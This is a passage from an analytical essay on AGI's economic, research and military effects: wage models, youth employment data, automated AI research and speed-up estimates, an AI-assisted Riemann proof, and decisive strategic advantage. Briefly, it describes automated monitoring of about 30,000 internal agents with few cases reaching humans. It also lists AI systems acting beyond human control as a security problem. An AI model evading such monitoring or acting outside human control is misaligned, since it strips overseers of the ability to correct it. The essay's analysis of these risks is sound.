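The estimate multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the average saving on each, so a critic can dispute either number. If AI affected 30% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be 9%. The case for a larger share of tasks has strengthened since 2024. Acemoglu wrote then that doctors would need much more reliable models before AI helped them substantially. By 2025, AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on one set of economically valuable tasks. That result doesn't refute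 him, because it doesn't show that firms can profitably hand over half of their work, but his estimate that AI could affect 4.6% of tasks now looks low.

His result also has little bearing on AGI because it concerns the first few per cent of tasks that AI takes over, whereas in the task model, what happens to workers depends on the last few per cent.

### Wages can fall before automation is complete

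Machines cost money and are limited in number. Korinek and Suh show that this scarcity makes workers less secure, because wages can collapse even while some tasks still need people.

Suppose the 100 workers share the economy with 400 machines, each able to do as much as one person. If machines can do five of the ten tasks, there are 80 machines for each of those and only 20 workers for each of the others. Workers are scarce, so they earn more than it costs to use a machine. If machines can do nine tasks, an efficient economy puts 50 workers or machines on each task. Only 50 people are then needed for the task that machines can't do, and the other 50 have to do the same tasks as machines. Nobody will pay those 50 more than it costs to use a machine. Competition between workers brings everyone's wage down to that level, even for the task that machines can't do.

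With 400 machines, the turning point comes when machines can do 80% of tasks. With more machines it would come later, because people would have more machine work to complement. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation, which makes labour less scarce, and investment, which makes it more scarce. They simulate four versions of the race.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
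|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never complete | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Very fast at first, with a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

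With the numbers they chose, the collapse leaves workers with just over a third of their original wage. In the two AGI scenarios, output grows by 18% a year in the long run. These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. The 18%, for instance, follows directly from the productivity, patience and depreciation rate they assumed.

The more important result is that wages first rise with automation and then fall. Good wages today therefore don't rule out a later collapse, which could be abrupt. In another example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% as machines become able to do the next few per cent of tasks.

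Two of their extensions have opposite effects on wages. Society might reserve some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, even when machines could do them, and enough of these jobs could keep labour scarce and wages rising. But if the economy also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment eventually stalls and wages fall to machine costs, even if some tasks always remain for people.

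Korinek and Suh also use their model to answer the common argument that new technology always creates new jobs. They break work down into very small tasks, such as reading a text or deciding whether to try again. At that level, a new job like writing prompts for AI is a new combination of things people already did, so AI that could do all the small tasks could also do the new job. Their answer is persuasive for AGI in the strict sense, but it doesn't apply to systems that can do only some of those tasks.

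### What a worker would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) begins at the other models' end point by assuming that AI with enough computing power can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, and that computing power keeps growing. Any job can then be automated, but automating it isn't always worthwhile, because computing power used for one job isn't available for another.

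He divides work into bottlenecks, which have to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. His examples of bottlenecks include science, national security, producing energy and delivering goods. He suggests hospitality, crafts and even the work of judges may be supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves.

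Restrepo disputes the common reassurance that people would specialise in whatever they were least bad at, as a poor country does when it trades with a rich one. He argues that this arrangement would break down as the AI economy grew. If only people did some task that the rest of the economy depended on, the fixed number of people would limit growth, so the owners of computing power would start using it for that task too.

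People would still earn something. Suppose the computing power needed to do a bookkeeper's job could earn £15 an hour in another use. A firm that replaced her would give up that £15, so she could charge up to £15 an hour. If computing power grew a hundredfold, output would grow about a hundredfold too, but she would still earn £15. If human work is measured by the computing power needed to replace it, labour's share of total income can't exceed human work's share of all the computing in the economy. As data centres multiply, that share approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to the data centres' owners.

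Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. A group of workers could always move away and live as people did before it, so they must earn at least as much by staying. But he compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power and in which labour is the only input. Workers today also use land, buildings and machines, which the departing group would have to rent in competition with AI companies. This is why wages can collapse in a similar model by Korinek and Suh, where they fall to what people would earn with no machines at all, well below what they earn with them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, although he expects AGI to expand the supply of many of them. His result also applies only to total wages, so some workers could lose badly while others gain.

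He observes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that in a world with AGI nobody would miss them. Workers would then lose the bargaining power that comes from being able to strike. His model doesn't predict when this might happen, because he studies the economy in the long run.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence so far of AI's effect on employment is a study of American payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They followed the same firms throughout and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect.

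They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

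Firms were hiring fewer young people for these jobs, while young workers already in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay hardly changed, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's classification of conversations with its model Claude to separate jobs that AI tends to automate from those in which it mostly helps the worker. Young people's employment fell in jobs where people used Claude to automate tasks, by about 10% for each standard deviation of additional automation. Where people used Claude mainly for help, young people's employment held up, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. One explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and complements knowledge gained from experience.

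The pattern is suggestive, but it has several weaknesses as evidence about AI. The estimated gap falls by half when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may affect graduates because it can do what they learned. The data can't distinguish these explanations, since none of the least exposed occupations employs many graduates.

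During the pandemic, the exposed jobs boomed compared with other jobs until mid-2020, then fell back to their earlier position by late 2022. A return to normal would explain a decline until then, but not one that continued for more than three years afterwards.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample, but only about 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources' estimates are close for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. ADP's sample also has more large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole, so the 19% can't be assumed to hold for all young Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings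 as early indicators, not proof of what AI caused.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs that AI can do most easily are often jobs that people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think researchers have therefore been premature in blaming AI for employers' preference for experienced workers. Working from home could also explain it, because a manager who rarely meets new recruits may find it harder to train them. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, and compared occupations, regions and firms with different exposure to AI and to working from home.

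According to Fortune (2026), early-career workers' share of new hires had fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points from its 2019 level in all four countries. Lambert and Schindler found that the link with AI became much weaker once they accounted for working from home.

The timing of the decline in junior hiring supports them. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, but those declines also began in 2022.

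However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find most of their gap when they control for remote work. It shrinks only from about 18 to 15 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of jobs. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they repeated Lambert and Schindler's method on payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may come from the data, because Lambert and Schindler rely on job advertisements and online professional profiles, and identify junior workers by role instead of age.

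The two explanations may also work together. Deming suggests that remote work made office jobs easier to hand to AI by splitting them into separate, written tasks. If so, it may not be possible to say exactly how much of the decline each caused. Remote work probably explains some of the early fall, and AI is a better candidate for the widening since then.

### Why software engineers remain

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a June 2026 essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, that engineers will remain essential. The task model helps explain why. Narayanan had estimated that writing code was only about a third of an engineer's job. If the other two-thirds still takes the same human effort, making coding free and instant would raise output by at most 50%.

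The number of jobs then depends on demand. If each engineer produces 50% more and customers want twice as much software at the lower price, companies need a third more engineers. If customers want only 20% more software, companies need 20% fewer engineers.

The "hasn't" in the title is well supported, but the "won't" is a forecast. It holds only if AI remains poor at deciding what to build and checking whether it works, or if companies keep people in charge of those tasks anyway. The software company had already handed much of its code review to AI, so the remaining two-thirds may not stay fixed.

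Narayanan pointed out in his July keynote that the forecast affects what people should do now. Someone who expects AI to replace people has reason to build wealth before her skills lose their value, while someone who expects AI to amplify people's abilities should invest in skills that complement it.

Employment data can't settle which side is right about AGI, because they show how firms use systems that can do some of the tasks in some jobs, and both sides expect most people to keep working at that stage. Steady employment doesn't rule out a later collapse, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise before they fall. A shortage of junior jobs doesn't establish that a collapse is coming either, because firms may be redesigning the first few years of a career. The data do count against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, and they make it harder to argue that AI has had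 no effect on anyone.

### Who would own the machines

Labour's share of American income has held steady through more than a century of new machines, but in Restrepo's model it falls to nearly zero. The distribution of income would then depend on who owned the computing power.

In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if machines can run themselves, inequality would grow without any natural check. In the past, owners who accumulated more machines needed more people to run them, which pushed up wages and reduced the profit on each additional machine. Without that need for workers, an owner could reinvest indefinitely without driving down the return. Small differences in owners' returns would then compound into large differences in wealth. If one fortune grows at 5% a year and another of the same size at 3%, the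 first is nearly seven times as large as the second after a century. People who own nothing fall behind both. Trammell and Patel conclude that only heavy taxes on capital could prevent this, and that countries would need to coordinate these taxes so that owners couldn't move their wealth abroad.

Other economists' models put conditions on that conclusion. Korinek and Suh find that investment still raises wages if enough tasks remain that only people can do, so the old check survives. The argument therefore applies only if automation is nearly complete. Restrepo agrees that income would go to the owners of computing power, but in his model workers can keep earning as much as before while their share of income collapses. That outcome is much less alarming to someone who cares mainly about living standards than to someone who cares about relative wealth. Restrepo also mentions that society could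 treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share the returns.

Profits on computing power might also fall. Korinek and Suh find that specialised chips could earn very high returns while they are scarce, but would eventually earn no more than other capital once companies had built enough of them. They add that this could take a long time. In the meantime, the companies that own the chips could use their profits to buy other assets, so even a temporary shortage could have lasting effects on who owns what.

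AI's likely effect on the size of firms is less clear. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because it is often cheaper to direct employees than to negotiate a contract for every task. AI could make both cheaper. A large company that could supervise thousands of AI agents might absorb its suppliers, but a founder with good AI systems might not need a large company. Some early evidence supports the second possibility. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Americans are applying to start businesses at well above the pre-pandemic rate, and that start-ups built around AI seem to have fewer, more senior employees.

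Many small firms could still depend on a few large ones. If 10,000 start-ups rent their AI from the same three suppliers, the market for their products may be competitive while much of the profit goes to the suppliers. Counting firms would then be misleading, and tracking who owns the computing power and how easily customers can switch would be more informative.

### Telling replacement from reorganisation

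Some of the usual warning signs could appear whether AI replaces people or changes what they do. Firms might hire fewer beginners in either case, for example. The fall in hiring would look more like replacement if it spread to experienced workers in the same occupations, and if firms began dismissing people instead of leaving posts unfilled. It would look more like reorganisation if young people found new jobs at similar pay.

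The pay for tasks AI can't yet do is a better guide. If people are still essential, automating some of a job's tasks makes the remaining ones scarcer. Once AI writes most of the code, for example, companies should be willing to pay more for people who can test it and take responsibility for it. If output kept rising while pay for the remaining tasks fell, labour would be losing its scarcity in the way Korinek and Suh describe, even if many people still had jobs.

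A decline in labour's share of income would also be consistent with replacement, but it could have other causes, such as dominant firms charging higher prices. The evidence for replacement would be stronger if the share fell in many industries at once, in proportion to how much of their work AI did.

The most specific sign comes from Restrepo's model. A good accountant's pay now depends mainly on how many other good accountants there are. If AI could replace her, her pay would instead depend on the cost of the computing power needed to do her work. Employers would start citing that cost in salary negotiations, and a shortage of accountants would no longer raise their pay.

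## Whether automated research would make change sudden

Other general-purpose technologies have depended on people to develop them further. Electric motors drove the machines that made more motors, but engineers still had to design them. AI might not need people for this, so both sides treat automated research as a special case. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade relies on AI replacing researchers, and Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks it.

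Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, in a note for METR (2026), found that writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some apply it to any feedback in which AI helps produce better AI, which has already begun. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people, or for feedback strong enough to make growth keep accelerating. Whether change becomes sudden depends mostly on whether the feedback becomes that strong.

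### When each doubling comes sooner

Much depends on how difficult research is. AI's efficiency doubles when it can get the same results with half as much computing power. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling total research makes AI four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, total research must quadruple for efficiency to double.

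Now suppose AI does all the research. AI that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research a month on the same chips. But each doubling also needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.3 years |
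| 1 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings would make AI about a thousand times as efficient. When *r* is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years, so it has to stop applying at some point.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts a measure equivalent to *r* at about 1, the dividing line, because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. But the estimates of yearly efficiency gains it collects range from 2.5 times for one stage of training large models to 10 times for the whole process. If inputs tripled in every case, *r* could be from about 0.8 to 2.1, so the data can't yet show whether the doublings would speed up or slow down.

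### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that AI research needs nothing except more AI. But researchers also have to run experiments, which take computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. If the number of chips stayed the same, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Some improvements work well only in very large training runs, so a company can't benefit from them until it builds a bigger data centre.

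AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. If training has two stages that cost the same and AI makes one of them free, efficiency doubles and then stops rising until somebody improves the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think AI is likely to cause some.

Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. Better AI brings in more revenue, which developers can spend on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that this economic feedback, together with feedback between fields of research, can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Whitfill and Cunningham don't think the evidence for any one bottleneck is overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

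### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic introduced an index of AI-led research in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

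Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Human review may also limit some of the gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was writing so much code that the company was held up waiting for people to review it.

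OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and their direction probably matters a lot, since OpenAI estimates that agents working alone completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

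Open-ended research is harder, because nobody can say in advance what a good result would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list their essay about this work as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The word "yet" is appropriate, because the study covered only two cases and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

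### Whether the pace has changed

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. They concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that they guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The Indian Express reports that they were confident faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and that they saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

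Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. The company had therefore not claimed a lasting doubling of its pace, but the difference between 1.5 and 2 is small compared with the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early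 warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

There are good reasons not to rely too much on the doubling. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and different ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's extensive redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

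Secrecy can also hide acceleration from the public. Thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had been steady apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

### Faster without running away

Research can speed up without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. The index combines many benchmarks into one score.

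To estimate how close AI was to making change sudden, the paper used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. AI had no clear benefit for engineers in early 2025, and the leading models had gained about 16 points since then. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, and the paper says even that is probably too high.

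Since 9% is about three-fifths of 15%, each improvement in AI would lead to a further one about three-fifths as large, then another three-fifths as large as that. The total would be about two and a half times the original improvement:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 2.5

So feedback could plausibly double the pace of research and still be too weak to make it keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same dividing line with a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics. Improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

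METR's November finding is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' September finding, though the two are not entirely independent, since Cunningham works at METR. He and his co-authors also think the feedback has been getting stronger, and a newer survey partly supports this. Anthropic staff using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, productivity doubles in about five points. If the internal model scored less than five points above Mythos 5, the feedback may already have been strong enough.

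That calculation assumes the survey answers are accurate, and they may not be. In May METR (2026) had criticised a similar Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and warned that such questions are hard to answer accurately. Even if researchers work faster, research as a whole speeds up by less, because experiments also take time.

### A proof that nobody fully understands

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI suddenly getting better at research. In November 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reports that the model had found overlooked solutions online. That month a system from another company, Harmonic, did prove the easier version of an Erdős problem.

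By October 2026 OpenAI had published, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much mathematics the model established.

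On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read.

Volunteers checked Alpöge's proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code compiled and that several independently written programs accepted the proof. Because a program can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, the communities also used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the standard version of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. His checks also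 covered a more general result for Dirichlet L-functions.

This verification is much stronger than most new proofs, or OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts, have received. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The proof supports the expectation of sudden change in one important way, since even Anthropic, which built Claude, did not foresee it. Three months earlier, in August, the company had said it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

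The proof is weaker evidence that AI can do research without people. Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, although he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted having a limited grasp of some of the mathematics. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Fields Medallist James Maynard said that nobody else fully understood it either.

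The hypothesis has no immediate practical uses, so one of the most famous results in mathematics could arrive almost overnight without affecting governments.

### Medicines can't be checked in a day

No software can verify that a new drug is safe the way Lean can verify a mathematical proof, so chemists still have to wait for clinical trials. AI could help by choosing better candidates, so that the same number of trials produces more medicines.

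Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in mathematics, games and software. They think computational chemistry might also produce breakthroughs while messier fields move slowly. AI research may divide in the same way, because a program can quickly test whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, but finding out whether the model gives good advice to a finance ministry takes much longer. AI could therefore become much better at improving AI without becoming equally useful for everything else.

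*Could AI slow science?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists publish more papers without making correspondingly more progress. AI could make this worse if it wrote papers faster than anybody could read them. Chu and Evans's finding that new ideas struggle for attention in crowded fields also suggests that publishing more papers may not speed up progress.

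This worry only partly applies to mathematics. Mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and its proof confirmed them all at once without anybody having to read it. But mathematicians can't use the proof's new ideas elsewhere until someone explains them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The paradox is a more serious problem in fields such as medicine or economics, where a paper can be wrong in ways that no program would catch. AIs might eventually read and test each other's papers there too, but many tests would still need patients or a real economy.

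### Whether institutions could keep up

People who expect AGI to change political authority fear that research could move faster than institutions can adapt. Cunningham and colleagues share some of this concern. They write that rapid change might give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. A company only slightly ahead of its rivals might also quickly gain a very large lead.

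Supervision inside AI companies is already strained. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action before it took effect, and a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People received about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in every 2,000 flagged. Human oversight therefore depends heavily on the software selecting the right cases, though this may be a sensible use of people's time.

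Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main bottlenecks are outside the model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

People can also slow down AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI research needs ever more computing power, such opposition could slow it as much as a shortage of good ideas would.

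The normal technology view is convincing about air traffic control and medicines, because changing them requires many organisations to agree. It is less convincing about surveillance software for a government that already has the cameras. Faster research is therefore most likely to threaten political authority when the discoveries are software that users can adopt without anyone's permission.

### What would settle it

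An experiment inside an AI company could measure the feedback much better than surveys do. The company would give some teams the newest model and others an older one, then compare how much useful research each team finished. If productivity repeatedly rose by more than 15% for each point on the index, the case for the sudden progress that the structural view expects would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if progress kept accelerating for a couple of years while the company's staff and supply of chips stayed the same.

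The normal technology view would gain support if the gains faded once AI had made the easy improvements, or if agents still couldn't produce open-ended research that experts accepted. But this would show only that AI research had not entered a runaway acceleration. To test whether bottlenecks outside AI research still slow change, researchers would also need to track how long discoveries take to reach hospitals, factories and government offices. If AI became a thousand times as efficient and those delays barely changed, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about most of the economy.

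Waiting for progress to look sudden could be a mistake. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. Governments would need earlier evidence, such as how much computing power companies give to AI researchers and what share of new techniques AI discovers. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the companies to publish both.

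## Whether AI gives states a decisive military advantage

A country that pulled ahead in AI research would still have to turn its lead into military power before it could force other countries to do anything. Scholars disagree about how long that takes and which countries do it best.

### Spreading a technology

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. One of his cases is the late nineteenth century, when the United States became the leading economic power even though Germany dominated the new chemical industry. If inventiveness mattered most, we would expect Germany to have taken the lead.

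Ding's explanation is machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. American firms used them to make guns, then sewing machines, then bicycles. American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, and manufacturers standardized the sizes of parts such as screws, so engineers could take their skills from one industry to the next. Ding thinks Britain and Germany spread these skills less widely. The case can't fully isolate the effect of spreading skills, because the United States also had more land, more people and a huge home market, but it does show that leading in a glamorous new industry isn't enough.

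In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply the same reasoning to armed forces, using electricity as their example. The French used searchlights to watch the Prussians besieging Paris in 1870 and 1871, at about the time the first industrial dynamos appeared. By 1914, about half the ships in the British battle fleet could each fire their guns together from one electrical control. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines. Over more than forty years, electricity made many small improvements to armed forces, and it also helped factories produce more of whatever an army needed.

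Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, but its weak electrical industry kept it from making full use of electricity. Only in 1930 did Russia produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Ding and Dafoe conclude that technologies like electricity favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

Daniel Drezner, by contrast, argues that general-purpose technologies level the balance of power, because private companies develop them and they spread quickly to countries that are behind. Michael Horowitz has outlined a similar scenario for AI. Ding and Dafoe reply that a country can buy a new technology without being able to adapt its army to use it widely. Their theory assumes, though, that people have to do the adapting. If AI could redesign a supply system or retrain a maintenance crew, a country might need fewer engineers of its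 own.

### Winning with a short lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that one country could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. Their argument concerns superintelligence, so it assumes much more than AGI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, the leading country would get a decade of AI development in a year, and could use the resulting systems to invent weapons.

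They distinguish two degrees of success. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its rivals, for example by destroying their power grids and communications with cyberattacks, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly", which other writers call a decisive strategic advantage, would also remove their ability to retaliate, perhaps because AI could locate every missile submarine or guide a defence that stopped every missile.

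They compare the winner to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because better weapons were only part of the reason a few hundred Spaniards won. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic killed many Aztecs during the war.

RAND's Jim Mitre takes both theories seriously. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked American senators what the government would do if a company's next model could supply the equivalent of a million top programmers. The testimony drew on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd, which lists five problems:

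- AGI could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives the first country to have it a decisive advantage.
- It could shift power more broadly, for instance by making one country's economy much more productive.
- It could help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems could act on their own in ways that people can't control.
- The pursuit of AGI could make war more likely, whether or not anyone succeeds.

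The broad shift could happen as Ding describes, over decades and without a wonder weapon. *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), NSI's summary of a talk by Mitre, reports his warning that progress on one of the five problems could worsen another. For example, a country that rushed to get a wonder weapon first would give its rivals more reason to attack before the weapon was ready.

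### How long a lead has to last

Suppose one country develops a military use of AI four months before its rival, and both then equip their forces at the same steady rate. At any moment, the leader will have equipped a larger share of its forces than the rival. The gap between those shares can never exceed:

largest gap = the smaller of (100%, lead ÷ time needed to equip the whole force)

| Time needed to equip the whole force | Largest gap from a four-month lead |
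|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 percentage points |
| 1 year | 33 percentage points |
| 2 months | 100 percentage points |

If equipping the force takes two months, the leader finishes two months before the rival can start, and during that time its enemy has nothing comparable. If it takes five years, the leader is hardly ahead, and a rival that equips its soldiers faster could overtake it. A rival that needed only four years would catch up 20 months after the leader began. The skills and institutions Ding describes therefore matter most when equipment takes a long time to field.

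Faster research could make a short lead matter more. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old rate. But the lead helps only if the country can build what its AI designs.

New warships and combat aircraft often take a decade or more to go from design to service. Over ten years, a four-month lead produces a gap of about 3 percentage points. AI could shorten the design work, but people would still have to build the factory, test the aircraft and train the crews. Some of the superweapons that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would also be slow to deploy. Finding every submarine would probably require sensors across whole oceans, and a rival could notice them and respond before they were all in place.

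Some equipment changes much faster. In Ukraine, both sides have altered drones and their software within weeks. An AI system that finds targets in existing drone footage could reach thousands of units soon after it worked, so a lead of a few months might matter a lot in drone warfare but barely affect the size of a fleet.

### Cyber operations

Cyberattacks don't require a factory, so a government could start using a new hacking system on the day it worked and run as many copies as its chips allowed.

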